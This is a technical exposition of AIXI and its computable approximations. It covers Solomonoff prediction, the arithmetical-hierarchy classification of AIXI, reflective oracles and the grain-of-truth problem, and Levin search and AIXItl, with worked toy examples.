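# Computable approximations to AIXI, from logical inductors to working agents

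## The ideal agent AIXI and what an approximation would have to match

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to act well in an unknown environment, assuming only that some computer program could generate it. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It combines Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which weights every computable explanation of the data by its simplicity, with sequential decision theory, which picks the action with the highest expected reward when the probabilities are known. No computer can run AIXI. Researchers have built and analysed many computable systems that resemble it, but in different respects, so the word "approximation" needs to be used with care.

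In each cycle $k$, the agent outputs an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the examples of a camera image as an observation and a chess reward that stays at 0 until the game ends, when it is +1 or −1. A policy maps the history so far to the next action. The agent should follow the policy that collects the most total reward up to some last cycle $m$, the horizon. In standard AIXI, only actions, observations and rewards pass between the agent and the environment. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, call such an agent "decoupled" and object that real agents are part of the world they act in.

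In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) points out that if an agent knew how its environment worked, and had finitely many actions, percepts and cycles, it could in principle find the best behaviour by going through every possible one. The problem is hard when the agent does not know how its environment works.

### Solomonoff's predictor

We first consider prediction without actions. Bits arrive one at a time, and the task is to give a probability for the next one.

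Solomonoff's answer measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$ on some fixed universal machine $U$, a computer that can run any program. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program prints it. A string of a million coin flips almost always has a complexity near a million, because no program much shorter than the string prints it. No program computes $K$ for every string. A program can only approximate $K(x)$ from above, by running more and more programs for longer and longer and keeping the shortest that has printed $x$ so far.

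The universal semimeasure $M$ turns this into probabilities:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum runs over all minimal programs $p$ (those without superfluous bits at the end) whose output begins with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. Equivalently, $M(x)$ is the probability that the machine's output starts with $x$ when its input is a series of coin flips. The flips produce a particular 10-bit program with probability 1/1024 and a particular 20-bit program with probability of about one in a million, so short programs count most, but long ones still count. The predicted probability that 1 follows $x$ is $M(x1)/M(x)$.

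$M$ is called a semimeasure because some programs print $x$ and then run forever without printing another bit. Their weight counts towards $M(x)$ but not towards $M(x0)$ or $M(x1)$, so the probabilities of the two continuations can sum to less than 1. A second form of the predictor, found for example in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026), averages over all semimeasures $\nu$ that a program can approximate from below, giving each the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$. For predicting sequences, the two forms agree up to a constant factor.

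Why should anyone trust such a predictor? Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, make a philosophical case, and argue that the scheme deals with old puzzles about induction such as the paradox of the black ravens. The mathematical case is shorter. Suppose a program of $K$ bits prints the whole sequence. That program is one term in the sum for every beginning of the sequence, however long, so $M(x_1 \dots x_n) \ge 2^{-K}$ for every $n$. Now measure the predictor by its log loss, the number of bits by which each symbol surprises it: minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Because the conditional probabilities multiply, the losses add, and over $n$ steps

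$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log_2 M(x_t \mid x_1 \dots x_{t-1}) \;\le\; -\log_2 M(x_1 \dots x_n) \;\le\; K.$$

If a 100-bit program prints the sequence, then $M$ loses at most 100 bits in total, however many symbols it predicts. A predictor that always assigns probability one half loses one bit per symbol, or a million bits over the first million symbols. $M$ loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct symbol a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 100 times.

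Real data contain noise, and there the argument goes through a property called dominance. One predictor dominates another if it gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the other gives it. $M$ dominates every computable probability distribution $\mu$, with a fraction of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$, and so its log loss exceeds that of $\mu$ itself by no more than about $K(\mu)$ bits on any string whatever. Hutter's 2003 paper extends this to other measures of loss. For any loss between 0 and 1 per step, let $L$ be the expected total loss of a forecaster who knows $\mu$. Then the excess of the universal predictor is at most

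$$2 \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu) + 2\sqrt{L \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)}.$$

With $K(\mu) = 100$ and $L = 10{,}000$ this is about 1,800, and the excess per step shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows. Hutter concluded that, computational issues aside, the problem of sequence prediction "has been solved in a universal way". Those issues are a very large exception, but they don't weaken the theorem itself.

### The equation

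AIXI puts actions back in. Hutter packs the definition into a single line, but it is easier to follow in two steps. Write $h$ for a history of actions and percepts, where a percept $e$ is an observation together with its reward. The first step gives every history a weight:

$$W(h) = \sum_{q \text{ fits } h} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

This is Solomonoff's predictor with actions as an extra input. The program $q$ acts as the environment. Given the actions in $h$, it outputs observations and rewards, and it fits $h$ if these exactly match those in $h$. A program that gets any of the past wrong can't fit any continuation of it, so it contributes nothing. Noisy environments need no separate treatment because each is a mixture of deterministic ones.

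The second step gives every history a score $G(h)$, starting at the horizon and working backwards. Let $R(h)$ be the reward that $h$ contains from the present cycle $k$ onwards. Then

$$G(h) = \begin{cases} R(h)\,W(h) & \text{if } h \text{ ends at cycle } m, \\ \max_{a} \sum_{e} G(hae) & \text{if } h \text{ ends earlier.} \end{cases}$$

In cycle $k$, AIXI takes the action $a$ that attains this maximum for the history so far. Each $\max$ picks the best action at a cycle, and each $\sum$ averages over the environment's possible responses, weighted by $W$. They must alternate because the agent will choose its later actions after seeing the earlier responses. A chess program similarly alternates between its own best move and its opponent's, but it assumes the worst reply, while AIXI averages over replies.

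The definition has two separable parts. The predictor is the weighted sum over environments, and the planner is the alternation of maximum and average up to the horizon. *AIXI Tutorial Part II* (Aslanides and Everitt, 2018) labels the same two parts "Learning" and "Planning" in the general formula for the value of a history. Either part alone would be impossible or infeasible to compute. The predictor sums over infinitely many programs, some of which never halt. The planner's search is finite but far too large. With 4 actions and 16 possible percepts, looking ahead ten cycles means $64^{10}$ branches, roughly a billion billion, even with a perfect predictor.

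### Two environments and a lamp

A toy example shows how both parts work. Suppose there are only two candidate programs. Program A is 2 bits long and has weight $2^{-2} = 1/4$. Program B is 5 bits long and has weight $2^{-5} = 1/32$. The agent can pull a left or a right lever, and a lamp hangs next to them. In environment A, the left lever always gives a reward of 1, the right lever gives 0, and the lamp stays dark. In environment B, the right lever gives a reward of 1, the left gives 0, and the lamp lights up after every pull. Two cycles remain.

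Dividing each weight by the total of 9/32 gives A probability 8/9 and B probability 1/9. If the agent starts with the left lever and then reacts to the lamp, it collects 2 in A and 1 in B, or 17/9 on average. It averages only 10/9 if it starts with the right lever, collecting 1 in A and 2 in B, so it pulls left.

The lamp lights up. Program A would have kept it dark, so A drops out of the sum. B still has its weight of 1/32, but with no rival left, its probability is now 1. The left lever now has an expected reward of 0 and the right lever 1, so the best action has switched. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs that contradict the history, while the rest keep their initial weights. The example also shows the benefit of the alternation. An agent that had to fix both pulls in advance could expect at most 16/9, from pulling left twice, which is 1/9 less than AIXI can expect by choosing its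 second pull after seeing the lamp.

The real sum is never this simple, because infinitely many other programs also predicted the lit lamp, including some that copy B for a thousand cycles and then do something else. Each of them is longer than B and so carries less weight, but some always remain in the sum.

### In what sense AIXI is the best agent

Hutter's papers describe AIXI as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) states the narrower, exact claim that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights. AIXI need not do best in every environment. Shane Legg and Hutter use this weighted average as a measure of intelligence, and AIXI scores highest on it more or less by definition, because its equation maximises that average.

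A small example from Hutter's 2003 paper proves that no agent can do best in every environment. In one environment, a first action of 1 leads to reward 1 for ever and a first action of 0 leads to reward 0 for ever. In a second environment, the rewards are swapped. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in before it acts, so whichever action it takes first, it gets reward 0 for ever in one of them. A predictor never faces this problem, because a wrong forecast does not change the sequence.

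The same paper's second example is a more serious obstacle to extending the prediction bound to agents. Suppose there are about a million possible actions, only one of which gives a reward. Twenty bits are enough to specify that action, so the environment is very simple. But an agent that does not know which action it is must try them one by one, and for any order it chooses, there is an environment in which it needs nearly a million attempts. An agent may therefore make $2^K$ errors however it is designed, while a sequence predictor makes a number proportional to $K$.

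### The choice of machine

All of these weights depend on the universal machine $U$, and nobody has found a natural choice for it. In theory, the choice hardly matters for the predictor. Any universal machine can simulate any other using an interpreter of some fixed length $c$, so switching machines changes both $K$ and the bound on total log loss by at most a constant number of bits. That constant can still matter for early predictions. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than $m$ bits, the bound gives no guarantee about the first $m$ symbols.

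Leike and Hutter proved that the agent does not inherit this robustness. For any computable policy, however bad, they define an environment that behaves just like the universal mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, and that gives zero reward forever after the first departure. They then choose a weighting that still counts as universal but gives this environment nearly all the weight. While the agent follows the policy, the environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same percepts, so no evidence shifts weight between them. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the environment holds 100/101 of the weight, any departure has an expected value below 0.01. AIXI will therefore follow the bad policy for as long as that policy's expected value is above 0.01. Leike and Hutter call such a weighting a dogmatic prior.

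Leike and Hutter also showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, including policies that never learn anything. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. Hutter's earlier proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal therefore does not distinguish it from other agents. AIXI is still optimal relative to a chosen machine, though even then it can stop exploring too early to find the best policy. This means that someone approximating AIXI has no definite target until they specify the machine, whereas $M$ is fixed up to a constant.

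### What an approximation can keep

A computable system can resemble AIXI by keeping its predictor, usually with "all programs" replaced by a smaller class of models that a computer can average over. Simpler models still get more weight. The class has to be much smaller. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter considered listing every 6-by-6 maze made of two kinds of tile, but gave up because the list would have $2^{36}$ entries, about 70 billion. One can judge such a predictor by how much more log loss, in bits, it incurs than $M$ in theory, or than the best model in its own class in practice.

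An approximation can keep AIXI's planner without keeping its universal predictor. It still looks ahead through alternating actions and percepts, but it samples a few promising branches, whereas AIXI considers all of them. Programs that play chess or Go by tree search need no universal predictor because they already have the rules. The test of such a planner is how much less reward it earns than an exact search with the same model. An agent can pass this test and still do badly if its model of the world is wrong.

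An approximation can also drop both mechanisms and match only a provable guarantee of the kind that makes $M$ attractive, for example that no rival in some large class can beat the system by more than a fixed amount. A logical inductor offers such a guarantee about prediction without using Solomonoff's sum over programs. It is a computable sequence of prices on logical sentences that no polynomial-time trader with bounded losses can exploit for unbounded profit. It has no rule for choosing actions, so it does not replace the planner.

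Researchers disagree about whether any of this is useful outside mathematics. By 2012, a single agent built on Hutter's theory had learned noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without knowing the rules. Hutter expected hundreds of arcade games to follow, then virtual worlds, then "some selected real-world problems". Fourteen years later, Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, write that practical, scalable algorithms derived from AIXI remain "elusive". Aslanides and colleagues describe AIXI and its variants as models of rational behaviour that were never intended as efficient algorithms.

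The sceptical claim is that no practical approximation to AIXI performs well on real-world problems. It is harder to test than it looks because people can disagree about what counts as an approximation. Genewein and colleagues also suggest that training a large neural network to minimise log loss on internet text can be viewed as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression. Someone who accepts that description has an obvious counterexample to the claim. Someone who requires a proof that the network comes close to $M$, or an explicit planner on top of it, may not count it as an approximation to AIXI.

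## Theorems on how far AIXI is from being computable

A program can approximate some uncomputable quantities by running forever and correcting its answer, but no program can approximate others. Anyone who hopes to build a version of AIXI first needs to know which group it belongs to. Leike and Hutter placed the agent on a standard scale of uncomputability in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), and did the same for its predictor in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015). They combined and revised these results in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2017).

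### The ladder of uncomputability

A number, such as the square root of 2, is computable if a program can calculate it to any requested precision and then stop.

The next level contains quantities that are approximable from below, meaning that some program outputs numbers that never decrease and that converge to the value. An example is the function that is 1 if a given program halts and 0 if it runs forever. We can approximate it by running the program and outputting 0 until it halts, then 1. This output never decreases and is eventually correct, but while it is 0, we can't tell from the output alone whether it will change.

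The guesses for a limit-computable quantity may go down as well as up, as long as they converge. One example is whether exactly one of two given programs halts. The guess starts at "no", changes to "yes" when one program halts, and changes back if the other halts too. It changes at most twice, but no program can always tell whether the last change has happened.

Even a procedure that can keep revising its guesses cannot always converge to the right answer about whether a program prints infinitely many symbols. Suppose one could. Then we could write a program that runs the procedure on the program's own code, printing a symbol each time the current guess is "finitely many" and nothing otherwise. If the guesses settle on "finitely many", the program prints forever, and if they settle on "infinitely many", it stops printing, so the procedure is wrong in both cases.

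Logicians sort questions into the arithmetical hierarchy by how "there is" and "for every" alternate in them. "There is a time at which the program has halted" belongs to the class $\Sigma^0_1$, which corresponds to approximation from below. "For every $n$ there is a time by which the program has printed $n$ symbols" belongs to $\Pi^0_2$. The limit-computable quantities form $\Delta^0_2$, the highest class whose members an ordinary computer can approximate. Approximating those in $\Delta^0_3$ the same way would require a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program halts, and $\Delta^0_4$ would require a stronger oracle.

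### Every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence

The universal semimeasure $M$ is not computable. The proof works against any computable predictor $P$ by building a sequence one bit at a time. The next bit is 0 if $P$ gives 1 a probability above one half, and 1 otherwise. $P$ therefore gives every bit that occurs a probability of at most one half, so it incurs at least one bit of log loss on every symbol.

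A program that contains $P$ can generate the sequence, so the sequence is computable and, by the bound given earlier, $M$'s total loss on it is finite. The construction still works if the program can only estimate $P$'s probabilities to within 0.01, because it can pick a bit to which $P$ assigns probability at most 0.51.

By the diagonal argument, no computable predictor dominates all computable distributions, since dominance would cap its loss on the diagonal sequence. $M$ does dominate them, so $M$ is not computable. Any computable approximation to $M$ must either cover a smaller class of sequences or have a weaker guarantee.

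Leike and Hutter use a similar construction to prove that AIXI is uncomputable for every choice of universal machine. If AIXI's policy were computable, there would be a computable environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent follows that policy and reward 1 forever after the first deviation. This environment has some positive weight in AIXI's mixture, say 1/1000. As AIXI keeps receiving reward 0, the expected value of following the policy falls towards 0 and eventually drops below 1/1000. Deviating is worth at least 1/1000, so AIXI deviates from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

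### The predictor is limit-computable

$M(x)$ is approximable from below: one runs all programs in parallel and adds $2^{-\ell(p)}$ whenever a program $p$ finishes printing $x$. But the forecast that the next bit is 1 is the conditional probability $M(x1)/M(x)$, and the ratio of two rising estimates can rise or fall. Suppose the current estimates are 1/8 for $M(x)$ and 1/16 for $M(x1)$, so the forecast is 1/2. If another program, with weight 1/16, then finishes printing $x$, the forecast drops to 1/3. If that program later prints a 1, the forecast rises to 2/3.

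The forecast converges, so it is limit-computable. Leike and Hutter give a short proof, due to Tom Sterkenburg, that it cannot be approximated from below. If it could, a program could search for an extension of the current string after which $M$ gives 0 a probability of at least one half, append a 1 to that extension, and repeat. The search always succeeds, because after enough zeros $M$ gives another zero a probability close to 1. The result would be a computable sequence on which $M$ infinitely often gives the correct symbol a probability of at most one half, which the bound on $M$'s total loss rules out.

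$M$'s forecasts sum to less than 1 because some programs stop printing. Rescaling them to sum to 1 keeps them limit-computable. Another remedy is to exclude every program that ever stops printing, but this requires knowing which programs print forever, and Leike and Hutter prove that the resulting predictor is not limit-computable for at least one universal machine.

### Ties between actions make the agent harder than its predictor

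Leike and Hutter let the agent live forever and discount its future rewards with weights that have a finite sum. The value of each action, assuming optimal play afterwards, is then limit-computable for the same reason the forecast is, but choosing the action with the highest value is harder.

Suppose two levers are both worth exactly 0.5. The estimates might be 0.499 for the left and 0.498 for the right, then 0.4991 and 0.4992, and the lever with the higher estimate may keep changing forever. Either lever would do, but a limit-computable policy has to settle on one. A rule such as "pull left in a tie" doesn't help, because no finite amount of computation can distinguish a tie from a sufficiently small difference. Leike and Hutter therefore show only that exact AIXI is in $\Delta^0_3$, one level above the values it compares.

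The problem disappears if the agent may fall short of the best value by some small $\varepsilon$. For example, a program can keep its current choice until another action's estimate is better by 0.01. Once all the estimates are within 0.002 of their limits, each further switch raises the true value by at least 0.006, so the switching has to stop. The final action's value is within about 0.01 of the best. Leike and Hutter's proof instead rounds the values to a finite grid, which has the same effect. They add that $\varepsilon$ may shrink towards zero over the agent's life at any computable rate.

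Their tables give the following positions. An agent's policy is "hard" for a class if someone who could consult it could answer every question in that class. The hardness results in the table hold for at least one universal machine, not for all of them.

| Quantity or agent | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| $M(x)$ | $\Sigma^0_1$, approximable from below | not computable |
| Conditional probabilities of $M$ | $\Delta^0_2$, limit-computable | not approximable from below or above |
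| Optimal agent, known computable environment | $\Delta^0_2$ | none given |
| The same, $\varepsilon$-optimal | computable | |
| AIXI, recursive value | $\Delta^0_3$ | $\Sigma^0_1$-hard |
| The same, $\varepsilon$-optimal | $\Delta^0_2$ | $\Sigma^0_1$-hard |
| AIXI, iterative value | $\Delta^0_4$ | $\Pi^0_2$-hard |
| The same, $\varepsilon$-optimal | $\Delta^0_3$ | $\Pi^0_2$-hard |

The rows for a known environment separate the difficulty of planning from that of prediction. Planning in a known computable environment is computable if a small loss is acceptable, so ties between actions are the only obstacle to planning in principle. The predictor is what makes $\varepsilon$-optimal AIXI uncomputable. Leike and Hutter prove this with a universal mixture that gives half its weight to one contrived environment, in which the observations at some point specify a program. One action then gives reward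 1/2 forever. The other gives reward 1 forever if the program halts, and otherwise the environment ends. The two actions differ in value by at least 1/8, so any agent within 1/9 of the optimum must choose the better one, and its choice reveals whether the program halts.

Leike and Hutter write in their abstract that AIXI is not limit-computable, and Meulemans and colleagues repeat the claim. For the recursive value, the theorems establish only that AIXI is no harder than $\Delta^0_3$ and that it is $\Sigma^0_1$-hard, which does not exclude a limit-computable policy. The stronger $\Pi^0_2$ bound applies to an exactly optimal agent in one specially built environment, which is not AIXI's universal mixture. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, more carefully write that exact AIXI "may be" as hard as $\Delta^0_3$.

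### Two ways to count reward

The iterative and recursive values differ in how they treat environments that may end. The iterative value, which Hutter originally used, adds up the rewards of each history that reaches the horizon, weights the sum by that history's probability, and then takes the limit as the horizon goes to infinity. The recursive value weights each reward by the probability of receiving it, whether or not the environment ends afterwards.

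Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. A second action gives a reward of 0.01, and the environment continues forever without further reward. An agent that maximises the iterative value chooses the second action, because no history that begins with the first reaches a distant horizon. Leike and Hutter conclude that maximising the iterative value does not maximise expected reward, and they prefer the recursive value.

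Using the recursive definition also lowers the agent's level in the arithmetical hierarchy. Under this definition, a longer horizon can only add rewards, which are never negative, so the value estimates never decrease as the horizon grows. Under the iterative definition, a longer horizon can also remove all the reward counted from an environment that stops. The agent therefore has to know which environments go on forever, and for some universal machines even the $\varepsilon$-optimal version is not limit computable. This difficulty does not arise if the last cycle $m$ is fixed, as in AIXI's equation above.

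AIXI may not be the best target, since it can stop exploring too early. Leike and Hutter also construct a limit-computable agent that explores more, based on Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp. This agent explores when it expects to gain enough information and otherwise acts almost like AIXI. In every computable environment, its average shortfall from the best possible value tends to zero, provided the discounting does not make its planning horizon grow too quickly.

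### Reflective oracles

AIXI is harder to compute than the environments it considers. Its hypotheses therefore don't include a world that contains a second AIXI, and the usual learning guarantees don't cover such a world. Giving AIXI a halting oracle doesn't solve this, because if its environments may use the oracle too, AIXI is again harder to compute than they are. The same happens with each higher level of oracle.

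Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed the reflective oracle as a solution in 2015. It answers queries about programs that can toss coins and can query the same oracle. A query consists of a program, an input and a number $p$. The oracle answers 1 if the program outputs 1 with probability above $p$, and 0 if that probability is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

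This permission to randomise blocks the diagonal argument. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives the example of a program that asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A fixed answer of yes or no would be false. If the oracle answers by a fair coin toss, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

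The oracle also divides the probability that a program never halts between the outputs 0 and 1. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle's answers must correspond to some probability of 1 between 0.3 and 0.5. A program can find that number by querying the oracle and repeatedly halving the interval. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) also notes that these completed probabilities are computable with access to the oracle.

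A reflective oracle answers questions about itself. Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm lists all possible queries and assigns rough answers to the first few. It then runs the programs in those queries for a limited number of steps and checks the answers for contradictions. If there are none, it adds another query and refines the answers. If every refinement leads to a contradiction, it backtracks. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the algorithm revises each stage only finitely often, and the answers converge to those of a reflective oracle. It follows that reflective oracles can't serve as halting oracles in general.

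Reflective AIXI is the agent that uses a mixture over all environments computable with such an oracle. The mixture itself belongs to this class, and so do environments that contain other agents of the same type. Even exact maximisation is possible. To choose between two actions with values $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$, the agent considers a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + V(\alpha) - V(\beta)\bigr)$$

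and asks the oracle whether this exceeds one half. If $\alpha$ is better, the answer is yes, and if $\beta$ is better, it is no. In a tie the oracle may answer at random, and either action is optimal. The agent never has to find out whether there was a tie.

So a version of reflective AIXI is limit-computable without needing $\varepsilon$, although the computation converges to action probabilities rather than to a single fixed action. Wyeth and Hutter point out that nobody has shown this for AIXI itself. Reflective AIXI is a different agent because it averages over a different class of environments. This class includes every computable environment that never ends, and all its members are limit-computable for a suitable choice of oracle.

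### Agents that reason about each other

Game theorists faced a related problem long before reflective oracles. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players of an infinitely repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy, if each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", a positive probability for what the others actually do. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. One such class for the repeated prisoner's dilemma consists of the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. If tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added, the class no longer contains all the best responses.

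The strategies computable with a reflective oracle form a much larger class with this property. In 2016, Leike and colleagues announced this class as a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, write that the earlier paper had not fully stated or proved a solution, and they supply one. Bayesian players who know the game and share the oracle converge to approximate equilibrium play.

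In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium of a single round is for both players to choose at random, but a Bayesian normally has no reason to randomise. The oracle can make the two actions exactly equal in value and then break the tie at random. The randomness needed for equilibrium therefore comes from ties, which also made exact AIXI harder to compute.

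If the players don't know the game, Bayesian play can fail even with a grain of truth. With the dogmatic priors described earlier, one player can repeat heads, heads, tails forever while the other always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the rounds but believes that any change would be disastrous. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and draws again. They prove that there are limit-computable strategies of this type such that, in any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response tends to 1.

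Wyeth and colleagues apply the same class to Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them, and construct beliefs for it that include its actual policy. The weakest assumption in the games is that all players use the same oracle. Different reflective oracles can complete the same program differently, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that real players would share one.

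### No known time at which the answer is good

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, describes limit-computable functions as those with an anytime algorithm. One can stop the program at any time and take its current answer, which will be close to the truth if the program has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is.

No computable function of the string bounds the time after which the guess at $M$'s next forecast stays within 0.01 of its limit, so a cleverer analysis can't remove this gap. If a program could compute such a bound, running the guesses until that time would yield all of $M$'s forecasts to within 0.01. That is enough to compute the diagonal sequence against $M$, on which $M$ would lose about one bit per symbol forever. This contradicts $M$'s finite total loss on every computable sequence. Reflective oracles have the same defect, because they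 aren't computable either, and the search that constructs one can backtrack after appearing stable for any length of time.

Running $\varepsilon$-optimal AIXI for a year gives no guarantee about the choice it has reached by then, because the theorem allows its guesses to be worthless for the first $10^{100}$ steps. A logical inductor computes each of its prices in finite time, but the rate at which they converge is uncomputable. Hutter's agent AIXI*tl* fixes a time limit in advance and has weaker guarantees.

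## Agents that search all short programs within a time limit

A program that searches through all programs needs a rule for dividing its time among them, because some never stop. Leonid Levin published such a rule in 1973 for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the two prime factors of a large number, where you can check an answer with one multiplication. Levin's universal search runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ of the computing time. It checks every answer the programs output and stops at the first correct one.

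Suppose a program $p$ of $\ell(p)$ bits takes $T$ steps to solve the problem, including the check. Since $p$ gets $2^{-\ell(p)}$ of the time, the search finishes within about $2^{\ell(p)} \cdot T$ steps. This holds for every program that solves the problem, even one nobody has discovered. The factor $2^{\ell(p)}$ doesn't grow with the size of the number to be factorised, so in theory Levin search is as fast as the best program up to a constant. But the constant can be enormous. If a 20-bit program solves the problem in one second, Levin search may take $2^{20}$ seconds, or about 12 days. If the program has 50 bits, the search may take about 36 million years.

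Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives an example of how little we can learn about an algorithm's speed from a constant-factor guarantee. A schedule cruder than Levin search's gives program 1 every second step, program 2 every second step of those remaining, and so on, so program 100 gets only one step in $2^{100}$. Levin search is itself one of the programs on the list, so this schedule is still slower than Levin search by at most a constant factor.

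Hutter notes that reinforcement learning does not fit Levin's scheme, because an agent has to act before it sees the consequences, and no quick test shows whether an action was the best one available. His agent AIXI*tl* uses a mathematical proof in place of such a test.

### Programs that must prove their claims

Hutter first considered keeping AIXI's equation but summing only over environment models of at most $l$ bits that need at most $t$ steps. The resulting agent is computable and takes about $2^l$ times as long as exhaustive planning in a single known environment. He rejected it because exhaustive planning is a poor standard to match. In chess, the agent would be guaranteed only to play as well as a program that examines every line of moves, which plays very badly in any reasonable time.

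AIXI*tl* therefore searches through complete agents. A candidate may choose its actions by any method and may store information between cycles. In each cycle it outputs an action and a number $w$, its estimate of the total reward it would collect up to the horizon if it kept choosing the actions. The correct value of $w$ is the expected total reward under AIXI's mixture of environments.

Hutter admits a candidate program only if there is a proof, in a fixed formal system, that the value it claims never exceeds the correct value after any history. He calls such a program a valid approximation. Without this requirement, AIXI*tl* would pick the program with the highest claim, even if that program overstated its value.

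The correct value is uncomputable, but a candidate can approximate it from below. Rewards are never negative, so a candidate can simulate some of the environment programs for a limited time and count only the reward it has found, since the remaining programs can only add to the total. More computation therefore lets it justify a higher claim. In the earlier example with two levers and a lamp, program A has weight 1/4 and program B has weight 1/32. Starting with the left lever and then following the lamp collects 2 in A and 1 in B. A candidate that has simulated only A can safely claim $2 \times 1/4 = 16/32$. One that has simulated both can claim 17/32, which is the correct value before dividing by the total weight, so a claim of 20/32 would be an overstatement.

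AIXI*tl* limits each candidate program to $l$ bits and $t$ computation steps per cycle, and its proof to length $l_P$.

1. Before the first cycle, write down every string of $l_P$ bits and check whether it proves that some program never overrates itself. Keep the programs with a proof.
2. Discard those longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle, give every remaining program the history so far and run it for up to $t$ steps. If it has not answered by then, set its claim to 0 and give it an arbitrary action.
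4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim.
5. Receive the next percept and return to step 3.

### Which competitors AIXI*tl* matches

Hutter's theorem covers every program of at most $l$ bits that needs at most $t$ steps per cycle and has a proof of validity of at most $l_P$ bits. After any history, AIXI*tl* follows a program whose claimed reward is at least as high as that of any program the theorem covers. Valid programs never claim more than they would earn, so the program AIXI*tl* follows would earn at least that much if left in control.

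The theorem compares programs by the reward they claim, and a good program may claim little. A candidate that would earn 10 but can justify a claim of only 1 loses to one that would earn 2 and claims 2. AIXI*tl* can also abandon a plan halfway. Suppose a candidate makes a sacrifice now to collect 10 in the next cycle, and correctly claims 10. If it then claims 0 in that cycle, which is still valid, AIXI*tl* switches to a rival that claims and earns only 1. Hutter raises the related problem that a candidate has to continue from positions other programs created, and compares it to taking over another player's game of chess. He expects switching between separate games to do little harm.

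The need for a proof excludes many programs that act well. A chess program might choose excellent moves by recognising patterns without being able to derive any lower bound on its expected reward over all computable environments. Hutter doubts that sophisticated programs ever produce good actions without some kind of justification, but he concedes that this justification might not yield an estimate of the reward in reasonable time. Other programs never overestimate their reward but are excluded because the proof is longer than $l_P$ or does not exist. A program can always qualify by checking its estimate in each cycle and outputting 0 when the check fails, but it then loses to any program with a positive estimate.

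No one knows when a limit-computable agent has reached a good answer. AIXI*tl* avoids this problem because it acts after a known number of steps and its guarantee holds from the first cycle. The theorem therefore shows that a computable agent can have a very general guarantee, provided that the environment cannot alter the agent's code. Hutter expects its behaviour to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as all three limits grow, but he does not prove this.

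### The cost of one cycle

There are $2^l$ programs of $l$ bits, and each may run for $t$ steps, so a cycle takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. At $l = 100$ there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ programs. A machine performing $10^{18}$ steps a second would need about $1.3 \times 10^{12}$ seconds, or 40,000 years, to run each program for one step. If each needs a billion steps to choose an action, one cycle would take 40 trillion years. These figures are upper limits, because AIXI*tl* runs only the programs that have passed the proof search.

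If a cycle may last one second and each candidate gets a million steps, the same machine can run $10^{12}$ candidates per cycle, which corresponds to $l \approx 40$. Such programs are at most five bytes long, hardly enough for a useful agent. A machine a thousand times faster would add only ten bits to $l$.

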